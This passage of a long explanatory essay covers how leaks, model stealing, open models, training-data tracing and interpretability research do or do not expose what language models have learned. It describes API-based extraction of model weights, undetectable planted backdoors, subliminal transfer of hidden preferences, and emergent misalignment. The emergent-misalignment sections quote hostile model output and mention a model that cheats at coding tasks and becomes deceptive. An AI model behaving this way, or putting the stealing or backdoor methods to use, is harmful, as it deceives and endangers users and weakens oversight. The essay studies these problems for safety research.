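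The EU's AI Act also uses compute, applying stricter rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Even if Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 were twice the true figure, the model would still be just over that threshold, so an imprecise estimate is good enough for this purpose.

### The same figures for two different models

Nothing in the leak helped anyone predict what GPT-4 would do. The clearest evidence is that the leaked size and architecture describe two versions that behaved very differently. The early version that Labenz tested did anything he asked, while the version OpenAI released after further training refused many harmful requests. As far as anyone knows, both had the same 1.8 trillion weights in the same arrangement and had learned from the same 13 trillion fragments of text. The further training changed the values of the weights, which the leak did not include.

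The leaked list has very little about this later training. It mentions some data from the company Scale AI and some from OpenAI, which is less detail than OpenAI had already published in its system card. The leak did not help anyone determine whether GPT-4 would deceive a user or how it would respond to a prompt unlike any in the tests.

Researchers could reasonably start from the reported architecture by recording which experts handle which fragments and looking for a pattern. But only someone with the weights can see which experts the router chooses. A pattern could also be hard to find, because 16 experts form 120 possible pairs and the router usually chooses again in every layer.

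Patel and Wong subtitled their report "Demystifying GPT-4", and it may have made the model less mysterious to engineers. They wrote about how OpenAI had split the model across chips, what slowed the model down and why OpenAI had accepted certain trade-offs. They were most interested in why OpenAI had made its design decisions, not in why the trained network gives one answer rather than another.

The leak did help on factual questions. The leaked number of weights was about a tenth of the minimum that Kodner and colleagues had guessed. The leak also made it more believable that OpenAI kept the details secret for competitive reasons. Patel and Wong argued that the company was hiding the architecture because others could replicate it, and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, concluded from Hotz's account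 that GPT-4 was "hardly a breakthrough" scientifically.

### Model dimensions recovered from outside

Outsiders can learn some facts about a secret model without a leak. In March 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reported a way to work out the hidden dimension of five OpenAI models using only the interface that OpenAI sold to customers. The hidden dimension is how many numbers a model uses to represent each position in the text, such as 4,096 in the smallest LLaMA. It often gives a fair idea of a model's total size.

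GPT-4 wasn't one of the five models tested, because the researchers used only models for which OpenAI had given permission. Three were older models, with hidden dimensions of 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048. The other two were versions of GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT was still using. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right, so they are much more reliable than anything in the leak. It also asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 figures, and they agreed.

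The researchers also recovered the last layer of weights from two of the older models, in a mathematically equivalent form, for less than $20. The corresponding layer in the smallest LLaMA holds about 2% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more than one layer, though *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) has since explored what can be learned about the layer beneath it.

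OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, so a company can still protect this kind of secret if it is willing to sell a slightly less useful product. But it can't hide a model's speed and price from customers, and The Decoder reported that analysts had used those two facts to estimate the size of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Whether a model's size stays secret therefore depends partly on how much effort outsiders are willing to make.

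Carlini and colleagues first tested their method on six models with published weights, where they could look up the hidden dimension. The method was correct to within one for five of them. For the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019 with a hidden dimension of 768, it gave 757. They investigated and found that the trained network effectively used only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

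## Pythia and OLMo: models with nothing withheld

Outsiders know as much about a few smaller models as they would have known about GPT-4 if OpenAI had published everything about it. In April 2023, weeks after GPT-4 came out, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models whose weights, training data and code are public, along with copies of the models saved during training. Researchers call such models fully open, unlike LLaMA, whose weights were released without its training dataset.

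*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained one model of each size on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. It saved 154 copies, or checkpoints, of every model: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps. All the models trained on the same version of the Pile processed the same text in the same order, and a tool reconstructs what they processed at each step. A researcher can therefore open a half-trained Pythia model and list every passage it had been trained on.

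According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, announced its OLMo series in May 2023, building on Pythia and an earlier open model called BLOOM. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 released the training logs and the data for every stage of training, including the stages that turn a base model into a chat model. Ai2 released the newest addition, Olmicro, on 30 November 2026, with five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights and 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as an update of Pythia, whose largest model does about as well as guessing on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam.

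Even the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 has less than 2% as many weights as GPT-4 had, according to the leak. Experiments on these models show what kinds of questions researchers can answer with full disclosure, but the answers might have been different for GPT-4.

### Checking a developer's claims

With a fully open model, outsiders can redo the developer's work. Ai2 reports that a trend line fitted to the benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models predicts the score of the largest to within 0.3 points. Anyone can download all five models, run the benchmark and fit the line again, which outsiders couldn't do with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. Anyone who doubts Ai2's account of how it trained the models can repeat the training. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one server with eight chips, and training the largest takes about a week on 16 such servers.

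Outsiders can search the training data of Pythia and OLMo to check whether it contains the models' test questions, which nobody outside OpenAI could settle for GPT-4. Ai2 also publishes the program it uses to remove test questions from its training text, so outsiders can look for questions the program missed. A search for exact wording won't find paraphrased or translated questions, so finding no matches is good evidence, but not proof, that the data doesn't contain the test questions.

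Researchers can also find out what a model memorised and when. Biderman and colleagues gave Pythia the first 32 word fragments of each training passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The memorised passages were spread through training about as evenly as chance would produce. Several of them had expected the model to memorise more of the text it met late in training, since that text would have had less time to blend in with everything else. The result means a developer can't stop a model from reciting private text by putting that text early in the training order. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting it early anyway, because the developer may then notice the memorisation before paying for the rest of the run.

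People who have only a model's weights can find some evidence of what it trained on. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, tested open-weight models on 200 books from Books3 and in extreme cases got a model to produce an entire book almost word for word, which is strong evidence that the model trained on that book. But a model may also have trained on a book that it can't recite, and checking that requires the dataset.

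### Tracing an answer with OLMoTrace

In April 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches all of a model's training data for the words of its answer. For the 32-billion-weight chat model in the Olmo 2 series, that data is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion word fragments. A computer can't read through all of it for every answer, so Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built an index beforehand. The index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, determines whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and repeats this with the remaining half. About 40 repetitions are enough for a trillion positions.

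OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. In one example, it found the clause "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". Everyday phrases would otherwise fill the results, so the program multiplies the frequencies of the fragments in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest scores, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. For an answer of average length (458 fragments), it keeps 23. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their topic matches the whole conversation. The process takes about four and a half seconds. The user can open a document about the Space Needle, read the text around the matching words, and usually find the address of the web page it came from.

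This shows that the words were in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of the answer or as evidence that it is true. If Ai2 deleted all of these documents and retrained the model, the model would probably still answer 1962, because many other pages must give the date in different words. The documents may also be off topic. GPT-4o graded the top document for each of 98 conversations and judged 63% of them relevant.

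In another example, OLMo correctly answered a combinatorics problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one line of the model's working in the training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is 210. That calculation appears in all sorts of problems, so someone would have to find the competition problem itself in the data to show that the model had seen it.

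Matches with training data are also scarce in a model's decisions, which people would most like explained. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same method on moral judgements by an Olmo 2 model. Of the text that matched training data, 86% was in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. This is presumably in part because decisions are short. Even when a phrase can be traced to the training data, its source seldom explains why the model decided as it did.

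Training data may still have influenced a model's output when OLMoTrace finds no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code breaks the long matches OLMoTrace relies on, so the true source no longer ranks first.

### Finding which data caused a behaviour

The most direct way to test for a cause is to change the data and train again, and Biderman and colleagues did this with gender bias. Starting from Pythia checkpoints, they repeated the last 7% of training with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. On a test of which pronouns a model associates with which occupations, stereotyped answers became less common at all four sizes they tried. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favouring the stereotypes to going against them. A second test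 also showed less bias, but its scores were noisy and the researchers weren't sure how far to trust them.

The Pythia experiment shows how much a particular change in the data alters the bias, which is more useful than the list of sources Schmidt wanted from OpenAI. It also requires a checkpoint and a lot of computing. If training GPT-4 cost $63 million, as a leak reported, repeating the last 7% would have cost about $4.4 million. A government could have afforded that, but most university departments could not.

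Some methods need less computation because they estimate a document's influence without retraining the model. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used one on Olmo 3 to find which writing supports its ability to reason about people. One of the colleagues was Mark Riedl, who had doubted that OpenAI had much to protect. They sampled 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion documents, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). The model's answers to questions about social situations drew unusually heavily on literature, customer support and question-and-answer threads. To test this, the researchers made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential literary documents. Its score on those questions fell further than when it unlearned randomly chosen literary documents.

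Full access has also revealed behaviour that nobody was looking for. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied the stage of training in which Olmo learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This stage had made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the "better" answer complied and the "worse" one discouraged the model from answering. It also found that the training had made Olmo more likely to write stories in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a behaviour that no sensible list of safety tests would have covered. Ai2 has an interest in advertising such successes, but it has published the pairs, so anyone can examine them.

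Another experiment on Olmo 3 went much worse. Rosser and Lee, whose supervisors included Neel Nanda, trained a chat version of the 7-billion-weight model on only about 25,000 example conversations. They picked out habits that seemed to come from this training, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of every question, and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They then ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, removed the top 10%, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

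Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern". After the researchers removed the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible, the model still told people that their feelings were valid as often as before. When they deleted every bold marker from the examples, the model still used bold type just as often. A version trained only on coding problems still learned to present both sides.

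Rosser and Lee's best guess is that an earlier stage of training had already taught the model to act as various kinds of assistant, and that almost any chat data brings out the whole character. They used a 1% sample of the usual data and trained only a small add-on to the weights, so full training might behave differently. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests, which became less common when they removed the examples responsible. This fits Goodfire's success in tracing compliance with harmful requests, among other behaviours. Disclosing the data can therefore help people find the source of some behaviours, but others may not come from any small set of examples.

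### Insecure code and hostile answers

People who know every training example can still be surprised by what a model learns from them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, and some of its answers were hostile, a result they called emergent misalignment. GPT-4o's original training data was secret, but the researchers had all the fine-tuning data that caused the change.

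*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives an example from a later experiment on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. A version fine-tuned on secure code finished a sentence with "end the friendship", while the one fine-tuned on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun".

Models trained on secure code, one of the original controls, did not show the misalignment. Another control kept the insecure code but presented it as educational. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this removed most of the effect, which suggests that the model was responding to the apparent intent behind the code. A reviewer checking the dataset for bad code would have found the same security flaws in both versions.

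*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) paired almost every harmful dataset with a harmless control from the same domain and in the same format, and the controls usually had little effect. The exception was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.275 on the benchmark's scale after training on secure code, while no other control produced a shift above 0.090. For that model, part of the apparent effect of insecure code may come from training on any code at all.

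The size of the effect varies widely. The original experiment used eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because they elicited interesting behaviour, so its headline rate probably overstates how often such a model misbehaves in ordinary use. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also mentions two weak replications. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and Dickson found rates well under 1%.

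Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that the fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier alignment, while *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues that it brings out a character the model had already learned. OpenAI, which had access to GPT-4o's internals, later linked the effect to a specific feature inside the model. The 6,000 examples fit all of these explanations.

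Knowing the data makes the problem easier to fix. Before their main experiment, Rosser and Lee tested their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then had a language model read every example and pick 6,000 to remove. Its picks included 5,837 of the financial examples, and after retraining, the rate fell to zero. Removing 6,000 examples at random only reduced it to 13.9%. But somebody first had to notice the misaligned answers, or suspect that bad financial advice might produce them.

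### A preference hidden in numbers

Later in 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference from data that seems unrelated to it. Unlike insecure code, this data looks harmless. In their main experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. The student came to prefer owls too.

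The strength of the effect depends on the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time when their teacher loved it, but students of a teacher that loved owls named owls only 9% of the time. When the teachers hated crimson or owls instead, the figures were 3% and 0%. The students had therefore learned something about the teacher's attitude to crimson or owls, not only its focus on them.

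*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that resembles the truthfulness experiment on Alpaca. Telling a model to love cats shifts its activations in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers learns the same shift, which makes it love cats too. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote, nearly all of the effect disappeared. They also found that some preferences don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither pushing the model in the supposed direction nor training it on the numbers changed its favourite animal.

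Fully open models were useful here because researchers could vary one part of a model's history at a time. Subliminal learning had seemed to require a teacher and student with the same starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on versions of a 160-million-weight Pythia model that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They also trained control students on numbers from a model with no added preference.

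When teacher and student were the same model, the student beat every control in 97% of runs, and in those runs the probability it gave to the teacher's favourite animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, the student beat every control in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. That is still far more often than chance would produce, so a shared history isn't necessary, although it helps a great deal.

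Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the numbers. They counted how often the teacher began a sequence with each number, then made up new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences had no other connection to the teacher, yet they kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models. In OLMo models they kept only 5% to 36%, so most of the signal there must lie in something subtler than these frequencies. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning in language models requires a training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each weight, but Tang and colleagues produced it without one.

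Someone inspecting the number sequences would have had no reason to object to them. A record of which model generated them, and from what instructions, would have been a much better warning. Developers now often train models on text generated by other models, so a useful disclosure of training data has to include both the text and its origin.

Even that wouldn't be enough to predict the result exactly. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not identical. Most of these experiments also concern harmless tastes in animals and colours, which are easy to measure but very different from a tendency to deceive people.

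### Behaviour that somebody hides on purpose

Nobody in these experiments was trying to fool an inspector. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can give some models hidden behaviour that no efficient method can detect, even with the full weights and training data.

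The proof doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces such behaviour. It requires somebody to tamper with the random numbers used in training, and the result about full weights covers two simple kinds of network that are much shallower than a transformer. It also doesn't show that an honestly trained model's behaviour is impossible to work out, and researchers did work out how the clock-arithmetic network behaves.

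Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that an attacker who works only through the labels on the training examples can't get this kind of protection. Training a model to recognise a secret trigger is a way of learning the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it the same way. But the defender needs those examples, and the result is about reconstructing a trigger, not detecting whether a model has one.

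Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training while it happens, for instance by having the customer supply the random numbers. Publishing the weights and data afterwards can't replace that check, because an outsider would still have to trust the developer about where the random numbers came from.

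## OpenAI's attempts to read its own models

OpenAI had all the details it withheld from outsiders, so the studies its own interpretability researchers have published since 2023 are a good test of the claim that not even the creators of such models understood them.

### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) on 9 May 2023, eight weeks after releasing GPT-4. The study used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Researchers had previously inspected neurons by hand, which is far too slow for a network with billions of weights.

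The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* describes a method with three steps. First, GPT-4 receives passages of text along with one neuron's activation on each word fragment and writes a short explanation, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Next, GPT-4 uses the explanation, without the real activations, to guess how strongly the neuron would activate on each fragment. Finally, a program scores the explanation by how closely the guesses match the real activations. For example, if the neuron's activations on "The film opens in Paris" are 0, 8, 3, 0 and 1, guesses of 0, 9, 2, 0 and 0 would earn a high score, and guesses of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9 would earn a low one.

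Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's announcement described most of the neurons in that high-scoring group as "not very interesting". GPT-4's explanations were also worse than people's, and the method worked less well on larger models.

An inaccurate explanation could still score highly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a later OpenAI study, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a case from this study in which activity occurred at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it occurred on every "stop" scored well because it correctly predicted all the activity and was wrong only on other uses of the word.

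The explanations also describe only the text on which a neuron activates, not what the activation then changes. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely in the next word or might help keep a running count of sentences. Each explanation summarises a correlation in some sample of text, so it could fail badly on unfamiliar text. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, and this way of looking inside the network didn't remove it.

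In May 2023, OpenAI agreed with its critics that it couldn't yet read its models well. It wrote of language models that "our understanding of how they work internally is still very limited", and that it had a long way to go before its techniques for studying them could reveal dishonesty. It had chosen to practise on a network with less than a hundredth of GPT-4's reported number of weights, and it could explain few of that network's neurons.

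The method would also be awkward to use on GPT-4 itself, because an inspector who suspects a model of deception can't rely on that model's explanations of its own neurons. OpenAI hoped that smaller, trustworthy models could explain them instead, but GPT-4 had given better explanations than smaller models.

### Sparse autoencoders

The work was difficult partly because neurons are a poor unit to study. One neuron may activate on several unrelated subjects, and the network may spread one subject over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, like the direction that Li and colleagues used to make Alpaca more truthful.

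A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes the activations at one point in the model and describes them as a combination of a few features. Then it rebuilds the activations from that description. Call the original activations x, the rebuilt ones x̂, and the list of feature strengths z. Most of the numbers in z should be zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this loss as small as possible:

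loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers. The second term is the sum of the active features' strengths, multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. This second term penalises descriptions that use many features.

For example, suppose one description uses a single feature with strength 10 and leaves an error of 2, while another uses two features with strengths 9 and 5 and leaves no error. If λ is 1, the first has a loss of 2 + 10 = 12 and the second has a loss of 14, so training favours the single feature. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 3 and 1.4, so training favours the more accurate two-feature description. Researchers have to choose a λ that makes descriptions short enough to read but still accurate enough to be useful.

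The penalty also pushes every strength towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a variant called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. They could then drop the penalty and train on the reconstruction error alone.

This approach partly addresses Bowman's complaint that researchers had to think of each question before they could look for the answer. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, but they still have to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the passages that activate it most.

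An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations accurately without helping anyone understand them. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible pattern of activations its own feature. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but its features would only list the patterns without explaining them.

### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

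In June 2024, OpenAI reported results from GPT-4 itself. Gao and colleagues recorded its activations five-sixths of the way through the network and used them to train an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion word fragments. Sutskever, who had defended keeping GPT-4's details secret, was a co-author and had left the company by the time the study came out.

Some of the features were easy to recognise. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) shows one that activates on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Examples include a programmer's remark that every software system has warts and a reassurance to parents that nobody's days are all wonderful. Many other features had no clear pattern, or also activated on text unrelated to their usual subject. About 7% of the features were "dead", having never activated in 10 million fragments. OpenAI wrote that it had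 no good ways to check whether its interpretations were valid.

To measure how much of GPT-4 the features captured, the researchers replaced the model's activations with versions rebuilt from those features and ran the rest of the network as usual. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the reconstruction against deleting the activations altogether. Deleting them ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction can score well. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred the comparison with training compute.

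A tenth of the compute is still enough to train a decent language model. If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right, a tenth of its compute would be about four times what Meta used for the largest LLaMA. The increase in average loss could also look small, as in the invented example of OpenAI's scaling equation, where cutting the compute to a tenth raises the loss from 1.30 to 1.40. Developers pay tens of millions of dollars for improvements of this kind because they make a large difference to what a model can do.

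The loss limits what a search through the features can verify. Suppose an inspector reads and understands all 16 million and finds none related to deceiving users. This would be reassuring about the rebuilt version of GPT-4, but people use the original, which also relies on the part of its activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The worse predictions show that this part affects the model's output. Much of it may be harmless detail, but the inspector would have no way to tell.

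An autoencoder is especially likely to miss rare behaviour. Training reduces its average error over billions of fragments of text, and a pattern that appears in one passage in 10 million barely affects that average. The autoencoder could therefore leave the pattern out with almost no increase in error, even if it were the one the inspector most wanted to find.

The clock-arithmetic network improved when Nanda and colleagues deleted everything their explanation left out, but GPT-4 got worse when OpenAI did something similar to it.

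OpenAI could rebuild activations more accurately by training larger autoencoders, but it estimated that a full map of a leading model's concepts might take billions or even trillions of features. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error. Their equations fitted the results much better when they included some error that would remain no matter how many features the autoencoder had. They suggested that some of the activations might be noise, or might have structure that autoencoders don't capture.

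Even with a complete list of features at one point in the network, researchers would still have to work out how the earlier layers compute those features and how the later layers use them. OpenAI acknowledged this as well, and its announcement began by saying that researchers "don't understand how to make sense of the neural activity" in language models.

Secrecy limited how well outsiders could check this work. OpenAI published its code, a set of autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2 model, and a website showing passages that activate GPT-4's features. Outsiders could read the passages and judge whether a feature's label fit. But without GPT-4's weights, they couldn't run the much better test of strengthening or removing a feature and seeing how the model's answers changed.

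OpenAI has also tried to build networks that are easier to read. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models that resemble GPT-2 but have more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. OpenAI hopes to train larger systems this way, but that would not make GPT-4 easier to read.

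### The features behind emergent misalignment

The best evidence against the sweeping version of the 2023 claim came in June 2025. OpenAI's researchers wanted to know why GPT-4o gave hostile answers after other researchers had fine-tuned it on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and found that it wasn't specific to code. Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance had the same effect. When they asked a version trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

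To look for the cause, they trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of the network. They gave 44 prompts to GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning, including one that asked what it would do as ruler of the world. They calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen and picked out 1,000 candidates.

A feature that rises along with bad behaviour may not cause it, so the researchers tested each candidate by adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o and counting the misaligned answers. They limited the strength of the addition so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. They also subtracted the directions from the activations of the misaligned versions to see whether the behaviour improved. They found ten features that made the original model misbehave when strengthened and made the misaligned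 models behave better when weakened.

OpenAI's researchers named the most powerful feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active when users try to get round a model's restrictions by having the model play a role. Several other features relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for satire did produce factual errors.

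Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, including nasty ones. Nasty or sarcastic characters are more likely to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice strengthens its features for those characters, and it picks up their other behaviour too. Looking inside the model gave some evidence for this explanation over its rivals.

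Later research broadly supports this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found the relevant directions in models before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it more likely that they are a cause and not just a description of the result. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the search in several models and found that features for sarcasm, manipulation, role play and getting around restrictions rose in all of them. Features for refusal and empathetic language fell. But most of the features that changed the most, such as those for the structure of a conversation, had no obvious connection with alignment, and the researchers had to sort through them by hand.

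After this study, one could no longer claim, as Yudkowsky had, that researchers had no idea how to decode anything in these networks. The Future of Life Institute's wording holds up better, because finding ten useful features out of 2.1 million falls far short of understanding the model. In late 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers still said of such models on their website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

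The toxic persona feature also became more active in cases where a behavioural test found no misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared in their tests once 25% of the health advice examples were bad, or 75% of the code examples. The feature became noticeably more active at only 5%, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. The researchers also trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. It too scored zero on the main misalignment test, but the feature had become more active, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

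### Finding a fault and showing that there is none

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their conditions had been favourable. Other researchers had already discovered the fault and written prompts that brought it out. It appeared often enough to be seen without collecting thousands of answers, and another model could recognise it reliably. The fine-tuning had been short and narrow, so the researchers could compare two otherwise nearly identical versions of GPT-4o and reasonably expect the harmful change to stand out.

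Someone checking GPT-4 in March 2023 would have had none of these advantages. They would have had no known fault to start from. They could have compared GPT-4 with its base model, but months of further training had changed so much that a harmful difference might not have stood out.

The researchers did try one part of the search without the prompts that revealed the misbehaviour, measuring features only on the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the 100 most active. A careful person reading those 100 might well have become suspicious. But the next step, testing whether a feature causes bad behaviour, required knowing which behaviour to measure. The researchers wrote that they didn't know how well that step would work without this knowledge.

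Researchers can show that a model has a fault with one good example, but to show that it has none, they would need to account for everything in the network that could affect its behaviour and know that they had interpreted it all correctly. An inactive toxic persona feature is evidence against one kind of misalignment, but only weak evidence against others, such as a model that misleads people politely for reasons unrelated to villains or sarcasm.

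Stopping a model's misaligned answers isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to cut one model's misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead cut them to 0.5%, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. They suspected that the health advice had mostly suppressed the spread of the problem without removing its source.

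During the same study, OpenAI's team discovered that a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which the company used for internal evaluations, sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. The behaviour surprised the team even though OpenAI had the model's weights, its training data and a working autoencoder for GPT-4o.

### When several explanations fit

Some researchers doubt that even a successful explanation of a network can be trusted, because a different one might fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. It has two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output.

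A network can compute XOR in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, check the reverse, and accept either. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know whether the usual tests would reveal which method their network used.

Méloux and colleagues began by deleting different combinations of parts from the network, and found 85 smaller networks that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to label the neurons as simple logical operations such as AND and OR. An average of about 536 sets of labels per network fitted the activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then worked in the other direction, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca's price comparisons, starting with two possible methods and looking for places where the network might carry them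 out. Using the same kind of swapping test as Wu and colleagues, they found 159 arrangements that passed perfectly, including some for each method.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the researchers increased the layer size from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of their networks had exactly one explanation.

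These startling numbers somewhat exaggerate the problem. A twin-engined aircraft can fly with either engine removed, but those two working versions aren't rival explanations of an ordinary flight, which uses both engines. Some of the 85 smaller networks may be spare capacity of this sort. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They don't think choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments.

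XOR is also unusually easy to explain in too many ways, because an explanation of each neuron's role has to fit only four possible inputs. When the researchers trained networks to do several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling noticeably after four tasks. A language model has to handle vastly more cases, which may rule out more of the rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results might not carry over to language models, but say somebody would have to show why the problem goes away. In a somewhat larger network that classified handwritten zeros and ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

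Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists can describe the same moving object with two formulations of mechanics and get the same predictions from both. If an explanation lets engineers predict and control a model, they may not care whether another would have worked as well. OpenAI could reduce GPT-4o's hostile answers by weakening the "toxic persona" feature, whether or not that is the right name for it.

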